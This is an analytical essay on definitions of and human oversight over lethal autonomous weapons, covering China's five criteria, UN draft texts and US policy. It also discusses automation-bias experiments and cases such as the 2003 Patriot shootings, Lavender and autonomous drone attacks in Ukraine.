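In an April 2018 position paper to a United Nations expert group, China set out five criteria for deciding which weapons a treaty might ban. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes all five and notes how narrow they are. Three weapons illustrate this: a simple landmine, the radar-hunting Harpy, and the version of the launcher-hunting drone that accepts no stop command.

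| Criterion | Meaning | Landmine | Harpy | Drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | It carries enough of a charge to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Arguably | No | No |
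| Evolution | It learns by itself from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected | No | No | No |

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five criteria almost word for word but now used them to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China would prohibit. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, provided they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide how to regulate its acceptable weapons.

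China proposes banning only weapons with all five characteristics, so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the ban. Kania explains that limited human involvement, an ability to distinguish legitimate targets or an emergency shutdown would each be enough to exempt a weapon. *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists mines among the weapons that have had rudimentary autonomous functions for decades. A landmine arguably meets four of China's criteria and falls outside the ban only because it doesn't learn. To be banned, the drone would have to lose its ability to tell launchers from trucks and also start learning in ways its makers had not foreseen, which would probably make it a weapon no army wanted.

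"Evolution" is also hard to apply because it depends on what people expected. If the drone retrained itself every night exactly as its designers planned, it would be learning but arguably not evolving. China itself asked for more specific ways to assess evolution and autonomy.

Some weapons also fit neither of China's two categories. The Harpy is not "unacceptable", since it attacks only radars and does not learn. But it is not "acceptable" either, because China's definition requires that humans be able to suspend the weapon at any time, and they cannot do this with the Harpy. Many missiles with no recall command would raise the same problem if they counted as autonomous.

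Some Chinese diplomats told Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode, two researchers on military AI, that they did not consider the definition narrow, because technology was advancing so fast, according to an extract in *China's position on autonomous weapons*. This is a weak defence, because the absence of human control is only one of the five criteria. A future weapon with no human control would still fall outside the definition if it had an off switch.

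The narrow definition suits a country that wants to support a ban and keep its options open. Kania found a much wider definition in the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary, which defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The launcher-hunting drone would easily meet that definition. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that China had not changed its threshold by the end of the 2025 UN sessions, and argues that the threshold excludes many weapons China is developing, some of which might fail to tell civilians from combatants.

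The UN expert group's own draft definition is much broader. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters beforehand. The definition would cover the Harpy and the drone with no stop command.

### A program that only recommends targets

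Now suppose the army takes the missiles off 20 such drones and sends their images to a headquarters, where the same network scores the vehicles and a program lists suspected launchers. Officers choose targets from the list and artillery crews fire at them. This is a decision-support program, which recommends targets but can't attack anything.

An unarmed system falls outside the Pentagon's classes, which apply to weapons. It also falls outside the definition from the GGE on LAWS, unless somebody connects it to guns so that the combination can fire without a person. China would exclude it because it carries no lethal payload, and argues in a working paper that autonomy raises no humanitarian concerns outside the "killing chain", for instance in reconnaissance drones. But the same paper lists observation as a link in that chain, along with orientation, decision and action, so a drone that films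 a truck to help a gun hit it is surely part of the chain.

The scales from automation research do apply. On the ten-level scale, the program is at level 3 if it gives officers a shortlist and level 4 if it suggests one target. Both are lower than the armed drone's level 5, so the program seems less worrying. But on the four-function model, gathering and analysing information are as automated as they were on the armed drone, and only acting has gone back to people. Sharkey's levels also fit, because they describe what a program presents to a person, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Officers who choose from a list are at his second level, and officers who approve one target at a time are at his third.

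Such a program could easily have more influence than any single weapon. If officers attack only vehicles on the list, every attack begins with the program's analysis, and no gun will fire at a launcher that the network has missed. If the network mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers, every officer who uses the list will see those lorries listed as launchers. The program has less influence if officers also check each vehicle against scouts' reports, and its influence depends on how far they trust its recommendations.

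There is a good case for not calling the program a weapon. Maps, binoculars and intelligence reports also influence attacks, and a definition of "weapon" that included them all would be useless. But the army can still examine the program by grading each of its functions and finding out what officers do with the list.

The schemes disagree about this program partly because they measure different things.

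| Scheme | What it measures | Question it answers best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether an operator or the weapon selects the target | Who chose this target? |
| Sheridan and Verplank | How a person and a computer share a decision | What happens if the operator does nothing? |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | The automation of each function | At which step could a machine's error enter? |
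| Sharkey | The kind of judgement left to a person | Does anyone have to think about this target? |
| China | Whether a weapon has five extreme characteristics | Which weapons would China ban? |
| GGE on LAWS | Whether a combined system can attack without an operator's intervention | Which systems might new international rules cover? |

An inspector with full access to a system's design could answer most of these questions. The inspector would find it harder to establish whether anyone really thinks about a target, because two officers with the same screen may have very different amounts of time, and one may be exhausted.

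## What human oversight remains in each class

To oversee an attack, a person needs enough information and time to think properly about the target, and the power to change or stop the attack.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out similar requirements. The users of an autonomous weapon need reasonable certainty about its effects where they use it, and effective influence over what it does. Anyone who supervises the weapon also needs constant awareness of the situation and time to intervene.

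A person who lacks any one of the three can't oversee the attack. Suppose the launcher-hunting drone flags a lorry loaded with pipes. An operator who sees only a warm, lorry-shaped patch and a score of 0.83 doesn't know enough to refuse. An operator with a sharp picture but four other alerts may not reach this one before the countdown ends. An operator who spots the pipes with ten seconds left can't stop the attack if the enemy is jamming the radio.

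Lack of knowledge is the hardest of these failures to notice at the time. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make the lethal decisions in close ground combat, with AI helping to point out contradictions in what they are told. The episode supports the need for good information more than it supports the claim that people decide better than machines.

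### Who decides what, and when

The table shows how the decisions about the launcher-hunting drone are divided in each class.

| Class | Before launch | During flight | After the attack | If the radio link fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Officers set the threshold; the operator sets the search area | The operator approves or refuses each attack | The operator checks what the missile hit; officers can ground other drones | The operator can't approve anything, so the drone can't attack a new target |
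| Operator-supervised autonomous | Officers set the threshold, type of target, area, duration and countdown | The drone selects targets; the operator can stop an attack | The operator checks what the missile hit; officers can ground other drones | The operator loses the veto, and the drone keeps attacking unless its program makes it hold fire |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Officers set the threshold, type of target, area, duration and number of missiles | Nobody makes any decisions | Officers study whatever images the drone has sent | Nobody loses control, because nobody had any, but officers lose the images |

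The less people can decide during the flight, the more depends on the decisions they made before it, when they knew least about which vehicles would be on the road. What they learn after an attack can protect vehicles only in later attacks.

A slow radio link also takes time away from the operator. If images take three seconds to reach the ground station and a stop command takes three seconds to get back, the 20-second countdown leaves 14 seconds for a decision. Boulanin and colleagues say that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. With a one-minute delay, the operator's stop command would always arrive too late.

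### When the link fails

If the enemy jams a semi-autonomous drone, both the launchers and the trucks are safe. A supervised drone still endangers the launchers when jammed, and the only person who could have saved the trucks can no longer intervene.

The army could program the supervised drone to hold fire or fly home whenever it loses contact. That would protect the trucks, but the enemy could then stop the attack with a jammer, so the army has a reason to leave this safeguard out. Boulanin and colleagues advise armies that expect jamming to rely more on other controls, such as restricting the type of target and building in a fail-safe.

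A drone that keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operator may not count as operator-supervised. The operator of a supervised weapon is supposed to be able to stop an engagement even if the weapon fails, and the Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a drone is operator-supervised only if it stops attacking by itself when the operator can't reach it.

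The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that, if the communications link was degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version does not include this explicit rule, though the practical difference may be small. A drone that starts to pick its own targets when the enemy jams it has an autonomous mode, so the department would have to treat it as an autonomous weapon.

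Neither version prevents a weapon from finishing an attack on a target that the operator selected before the link failed, and several real weapons can do this. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing contact, according to Just Security. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets at Russian airfields on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths without a signal and detonate by themselves.

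Unlike an airfield, a truck on a public road can move after the operator sees it. Suppose the operator correctly approves an attack on a launcher, the link fails, and the launcher drives under a bridge. Three similar vehicles come out on the other side. The drone has permission to attack one of them, but the operator can't tell it which one.

A weapon's class can also be disputed when it operates without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes. A 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use in Libya, without such a link, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which the manufacturer disputes.

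### A supervised gun and three missiles

Operators have the least time to intervene when a weapon defends against missiles. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 5 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 5,000 ÷ 300 = 16.7 seconds. The ship's gun is in automatic mode, so it fires by itself unless an operator stops it. The operator needs 8 seconds to check whether something on the radar is really an enemy missile.

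If two missiles approach together, the operator can check them one after the other in 16 seconds. Checking three would take 24 seconds, and the third missile would arrive more than seven seconds before the operator finished.

Even two is optimistic, because the second missile is only 200 metres from the ship when the operator finishes checking it. If the gun has to fire while a missile is still at least a kilometre away, the operator has 13.3 seconds and can check only one. In general, the number of objects that one operator can check is

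*n* = (*D* − *d*) / (*v* · *c*), rounded down,

where *D* is the distance at which the radar detects them, *d* is the distance by which the gun must fire, *v* is their speed and *c* is the time each check takes. A radar that detected the missiles at 9 kilometres would let the operator check three. If the missiles flew twice as fast and the radar detected them at 5 kilometres, the operator could not check any.

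Automatic mode can still be a reasonable choice. If the gun had to wait for approval, the missiles the operator had no time to check would hit the ship. In automatic mode the gun can fire at all of them, though it might also fire at a friendly aircraft it misidentifies as a missile. The operator can do little about that in 13 seconds, so the crew has to reduce the risk beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues recommend stricter controls on the weapon and its surroundings when events move too fast for a person. A navy can declare a zone closed to civilian ships and aircraft, and switch the gun to automatic only when an attack seems likely.

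A navy could also assign more operators. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots. It says that running robotic vehicles safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. If the missile counts as the only payload, one launcher-hunting drone would need three people and a fleet of 20 would need 41. The formula is only a rough guide, since Murphy and Burke also found that too many people make coordination inefficient, but it requires far more people than the single operator Anduril advertises for a team of autonomous systems.

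The operator of a single supervised launcher-hunting drone will usually have enough time to assess each alert, because eight alerts in a week will seldom arrive at the same time. The operator is more likely to lack information, since 20 seconds of thermal video of a tarpaulin may not show what is under it.

### Oversight that ends at launch

Nobody can stop the version of the drone that accepts no commands, so people can oversee it only by setting limits before launch. They can estimate in advance how much those limits will achieve.

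Suppose the search area contains 40 civilian trucks and the army has set the threshold at 0.5, where the recogniser falsely matches 1% of trucks. The expected number of wrong selections is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. Doubling the radius of a circular search area makes the area four times as large. If trucks are equally common throughout, it then contains 160 trucks and the expected number of wrong selections rises to 1.6.

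| Search | Trucks exposed | Expected wrong selections | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original area | 40 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Four times the area | 160 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Original area for three hours, with 20 more trucks arriving each hour | 100 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Original area, threshold raised to 0.8 | 40 | 0.04 | 4% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, where *f* is the false-match rate and *T* the number of trucks. This formula assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be. If a pipeline company is moving its whole fleet that day, the drone could make the same mistake about every truck. The formula also assumes only one chance of a false match per truck, but a drone that circles for hours will film the same truck from many angles, and any of those images might score above the threshold.

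The drone can attack a wrongly selected target only while it has missiles left. It carries only one missile, so it can destroy at most one truck, however large the area. Boulanin and colleagues therefore list the number of munitions among the things users need to know.

The possible controls fall into three groups. Users can restrict the weapon itself by limiting its type of target, where and for how long it operates, and what damage it can do, and by adding a fail-safe. They can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. An army will usually need all three kinds of control, though no single mix suits every weapon. Nobody can supervise the launcher-hunting drone without a communications link, so the other two kinds have to compensate for the lack of supervision.

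Limiting the type of target helps only if civilians do not own similar things. Boulanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about target descriptions that could fit both military and civilian vehicles, unless users can reliably keep the civilian ones out of the area. "Truck-mounted launcher" has this problem when a tarpaulin covers the tubes, because the launcher then looks like an ordinary truck. The army could choose a narrower description that few civilian trucks would fit, such as "a vehicle that has just fired a rocket". But then the drone could attack a launcher only after it had fired, and the description would still fit a launcher whose crew had since surrendered.

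Searching a smaller area puts fewer trucks at risk, but it may also find fewer launchers. If both are spread evenly, halving the area halves the number of correct and mistaken attacks alike, so each attack is still as likely to be wrong. To improve those odds, the commander has to choose a place with few trucks for each launcher, such as a track inside a military base. That takes knowledge of the place, so a general rule about the size of search areas can't replace the commander's judgement.

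The longer a weapon operates, the more out of date the commander's information becomes. The commander may have counted 40 trucks in a satellite image taken an hour before launch, but by the afternoon there could be a market beside the road. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want tighter limits on everything else when a weapon operates for a long time. They also argue that decisions made by designers and testers can't replace controls at the point of use. Testers can measure how often the recogniser makes mistakes on test images, but they can't know how many trucks will be on the road on the day the weapon is used.

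### "Human judgment" or "human control"

Governments and campaigners disagree about what to call the oversight they want. The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", while many other governments and campaign groups prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought to the centre of the debate in 2013. The best case for "appropriate human judgment", drawn mainly from Horowitz, goes like this:

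1. A person who authorises an attack is responsible for it, even if nobody can recall the weapon.
2. Armies already use many missiles and bombs that nobody can recall, and can use them lawfully.
3. How much human judgement an attack needs depends on where it happens and what else is there.
4. A rule should therefore require an informed human decision before anyone uses force, and let the circumstances determine how much further oversight is needed.

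Horowitz supports the point about circumstances by comparing two possible future weapons. One is an uncrewed aircraft whose software has passed thorough tests. A commander sends it into an active war zone to attack enemy bombers. The other is an autonomous tank, which would encounter far more varied targets and situations. Horowitz expects the tank to need much more human oversight and a narrower mission. Ramos likewise thinks autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude, but not in a street full of rubble and civilians.

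The argument depends heavily on the word "informed". A commander who expects the drone to select 1.6 civilian trucks makes an informed decision to launch it, though perhaps a terrible one, while one who has no idea how many trucks are in the area still exercises judgement of a sort. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator for more input if it can't complete its engagements within the time and area its users intended. A ten-hour search of a motorway would meet that requirement if the users intended one.

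The case for "meaningful human control" starts from the particular attack:

1. The laws of war require people to judge an attack in its actual circumstances, including the danger to civilians.
2. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.
3. A judgement protects nobody unless the person can act on it, by limiting the weapon beforehand or stopping it afterwards.
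4. It is fair to hold people accountable for an attack only if they had this kind of control.
5. States should therefore ban weapons that do not allow such control, and regulate the rest so that people keep it.

Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control" because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. For example, the operator who sees the pipes but can't reach the drone lacks control despite having good judgement.

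The premise about accountability, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), seems too strong. A court could punish a commander for launching a weapon that nobody could control, because doing so was reckless. The premise is more convincing when everyone has been careful. If a commander accepts an expected 0.04 wrong selections and the drone destroys a truck anyway, a civilian may be dead although nobody did anything blameworthy.

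The US government has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because many existing weapons would fail the standard it implies, which is also why Horowitz dislikes the word "loop". This is a good objection to a rule that someone must always be able to intervene, but it is much weaker against the form of control that Boulanin and colleagues propose, which includes limits set before launch. They accept that a weapon aimed only at objects might need no supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if other limits made its users certain enough that civilians were safe.

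Each side rightly accuses the other of vagueness. The directive still doesn't define "appropriate", as Human Rights Watch complains. In 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had removed "control" from one passage partly because people kept asking what the word meant and how it differed from "judgment". In Just Security, Tan finds the two phrases equally ambiguous.

The American reply, that the right level depends on the context, is only a reason not to set one number for every weapon. Most roads have a speed limit even though drivers must also adjust their speed to the weather and traffic. An army could similarly require every commander to estimate how many civilian vehicles a weapon will encounter, set a time when it must stop, and record who can intervene, while allowing different answers for a ship and a motorway. Either phrase could cover such a rule but would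 be of little use without one.

Diplomats have tried to combine the phrases. CCW GGE LAWS (2025), the UN expert group's draft of December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. In March 2026 the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the women's peace organisation WILPF, and many delegations objected. By September the draft referred to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns, presumably because "control" alone does not specify who or what is in control. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the words did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

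The wording probably matters less than what happens to a weapon that fails the test. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) would accept either "meaningful human control" or the combined phrase, provided that states banned weapons that inherently lacked it. The United States opposes a binding treaty, and a November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. A commander who wanted to send the drone over a motorway for ten hours would therefore be limited mainly by the existing laws of war and by how the officers in charge interpreted "appropriate".

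## How well people check machines in practice

An operator with good information, enough time and the power to refuse might still not check a machine's work. In the launcher hunt, the drone flags six launchers and two civilian trucks in a week. If the operator approves all eight attacks, the trucks are no safer than if the drone fired by itself.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes an operator more likely to approve an attack on a truck. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is good, which would let launchers escape.

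### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

In one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adult civilians in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

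Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

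However, changing an answer to follow a machine's advice is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The results are therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who fails to notice its errors.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at those errors directly in *What is Human in Judgment?* They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%.

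These percentages make both groups look better than they were, because the AI gave wrong advice in only about half of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets were much better at the task in practice, but the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for that. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but they also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the cause.

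They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which would make algorithm aversion the much bigger problem. These figures are doubtful. They are supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The cadets had roughly 520 easy rounds with AI advice, and since the advice was random, it should have contradicted them in about 260. But the count covers 516, so it probably includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept it.

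Cadets have not yet had to approve a real strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes tests on people closer to that work, using a replica of a real program that recommends targets. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

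*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives more detail about what is evidently the same study. Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than if it came from the program, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found no automation bias but warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

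This is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically defer to a computer. But it measures how often people approve strikes, not how well they catch mistakes. If officers approved 90% of a human analyst's mistaken recommendations and 80% of a program's, they would be warier of the program but still approve most of its mistaken strikes. Extra information that raises approval of the program's recommendations helps only if those recommendations are sound. A reader of Schneier's blog also wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were studying them.

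*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found almost the opposite. Participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in uncertain images, and they usually reversed their judgement when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random.

The most likely explanation for the difference is how sure people felt about what they had seen. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia video clips of a person who took out a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference, and the cadets mostly relied on what they saw for themselves. But only 27 of them saw blurred footage,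 where labels would matter most, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect there.

The operator of the launcher-hunting drone, looking at a tarpaulin through a thermal camera, is probably more like Holbrook's participants. Three other features of the drone's work make these experiments an uncertain guide to it.

In the aircraft test, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice. The drone's operator sees the alert first, which may affect how the vehicle looks to them. An army could copy the experiment by showing the operator an image without a score and asking what it shows. This would take longer, but it would also record how often the operator and the network disagreed.

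The AI in that test was also wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy a system that inaccurate. The results are probably too optimistic, because people have less reason to check a machine that is usually right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. After 200 correct alerts, an operator has good reason to trust the next one, even though it may wrongly flag a truck.

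These experiments showed people advice that they could accept or reject, so they did not test what happens when a machine fails to raise an alert. In the launcher hunt, even a sceptical operator who saw only the network's alerts could not have corrected its four misses. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that software can narrow a commander's choices before the commander knows there is a choice to make.

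### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted a very broad description of such missiles. An electronic system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had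 waited.

A minute is three times as long as the countdown on the supervised version of the launcher-hunting drone. More time might have saved the Tornado, but mainly because the machine would have corrected itself. The crew had little independent information they could use to correct it. Their screen showed a missile, nothing identified the object as friendly, and if it was a missile, waiting could have killed them.

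The Patriot system misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The army's habit of relying on the automated settings made the failures more likely.

It would therefore be unfair to blame the shootings only on gullible operators. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military can instruct its personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who follows such an instruction is obeying orders. The mistake belongs to the senior people who wrote the procedure, so experiments on individuals would not reveal it.

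### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published claims by anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program used in the war in Gaza. According to the officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and people sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The same reader of Schneier's blog quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that repeats both figures.

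The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, only a commander in the Israeli military can make the final decision to use force. That may well be true, but a commander can make that decision in 20 seconds, so it does not answer the allegation.

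Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders would accept. If so, the main problem was the threshold commanders set rather than careless reviewers. When commanders accept weaker evidence, more civilians end up on the list, and a reviewer who applies the commanders' standard correctly will approve some of them.

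The evidence for the 20-second check is serious but unsettled. It comes from anonymous people who said they had taken part, and the military disputes their account. It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 people were checked so briefly, or how much work other analysts had done beforehand.

The figure at least shows how much time proper checking would take. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the review would take more than 6,000 hours, or about three working years. An army that wants the longer check has to assign many more reviewers or accept fewer targets.

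Shereshevsky considers this growth in scale a more serious danger than automation bias. In one example from the essay, a traditional process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day. A single officer working an eight-hour shift without breaks would have less than ten minutes for each of those 50. Even if every target were lawful, armies might attack many that they would previously have left alone for lack of capacity.

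American targeting has become much faster too. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an army corps used a program called Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who promised in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Whether that promise protects anyone depends on how many decisions each person has to make.

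### Attacks with no operator after launch

Some recent attacks reportedly left nobody with even 20 seconds to intervene. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Attack | What people decided beforehand | What they could stop after launch | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kargu-2 drones in Libya, 2020 | Reportedly, to let the drones attack without a data link | Nothing, if the drones flew in that mode | Weak and disputed |
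| Test near Bakhmut, around 2024 | The area to search; the drones could attack any target in it | Nothing once the drones had entered the area | One manufacturer's account |
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A particular petrol station, and the kinds of object to attack | Nothing | Good on the missing radio link, weaker on the final choice of target |

The Libyan case is the best known and has the weakest support. The 2021 UN report did not explain how its authors knew which mode the drones were in, and it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone by itself. A drone capable of attacking alone may have done so, but an operator may instead have been flying it, and the manufacturer disputes that it was autonomous.

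The account of the Bakhmut test comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the head of Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone maker. He spoke to New Scientist at a press conference organised by a Ukrainian embassy, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Сизов's *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (2026) reports that the drones then lost contact with their operator.

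Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports ten drones and at least two deaths, and quotes Kokhanovskyi as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the choice of area was the only safeguard for people there, and a wounded or surrendering soldier would have been as much a target as one who was fighting.

The test plausibly took place, since the technology it needed was not very advanced. It is less certain that the drones killed anyone. Piloted drones found the bodies afterwards, in a place where many other weapons could have killed the soldiers, and the person who tells the story makes drones for a living. Kokhanovskyi did call it a one-off test that the company never put into general use.

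The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better because investigators could examine wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, says that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Some attack drones receive commands through a long fibre-optic cable instead of an antenna, but investigators would presumably have noticed a cable.

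Investigators also found stored images of the terrain, which could have kept the drone on course, and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered computers were its Jetson Orin model. But the photographs in the New York Times show two other drones of the same type. The claims about the drone that killed the civilians depend on Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined it.

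By their account, Russian operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators had selected a category of target, not a victim. But they had apparently also selected a place. The tanks at a particular petrol station are arguably a specific target group under the Pentagon's definitions, so the drone might count as semi-autonomous. People decided to attack a petrol station in a city. The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been bad steering, not a failure to recognise propane tanks. An operator with live video might have turned the drone away, or flown it into the tanks and killed more people.

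In other attacks, people kept part of the final choice. Meduza reports that, until recently, the only large-scale use of machine vision by either side in Ukraine was to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Operation Spiderweb was close to this pattern, since operators chose the final groups of targets on Russian airfields. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself, but this does not establish whether a person or the drone selected the target in any particular strike.

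### People without machines also make mistakes

These systems should be compared with real soldiers, who sometimes misidentify people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower version, in which the system correctly showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was diving. In both versions, the crew should have trusted the system. The Ranger platoon that Ramos led in Afghanistan also fired at the wrong location, with no AI involved.

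The Australian cadets' results give a rough idea of how often people make such errors, even in a quiet room. The cadets made the correct decision in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. An unusually shaped camera caused many of the errors. When clear footage showed a person in military clothing and the AI label was wrong, the chance of a correct decision, estimated with a statistical model, was 94% if the person produced a rifle and 32% if they produced the camera. The cadets were usually still confident when they were wrong, so an operator's confidence is not a reliable sign of a good decision.

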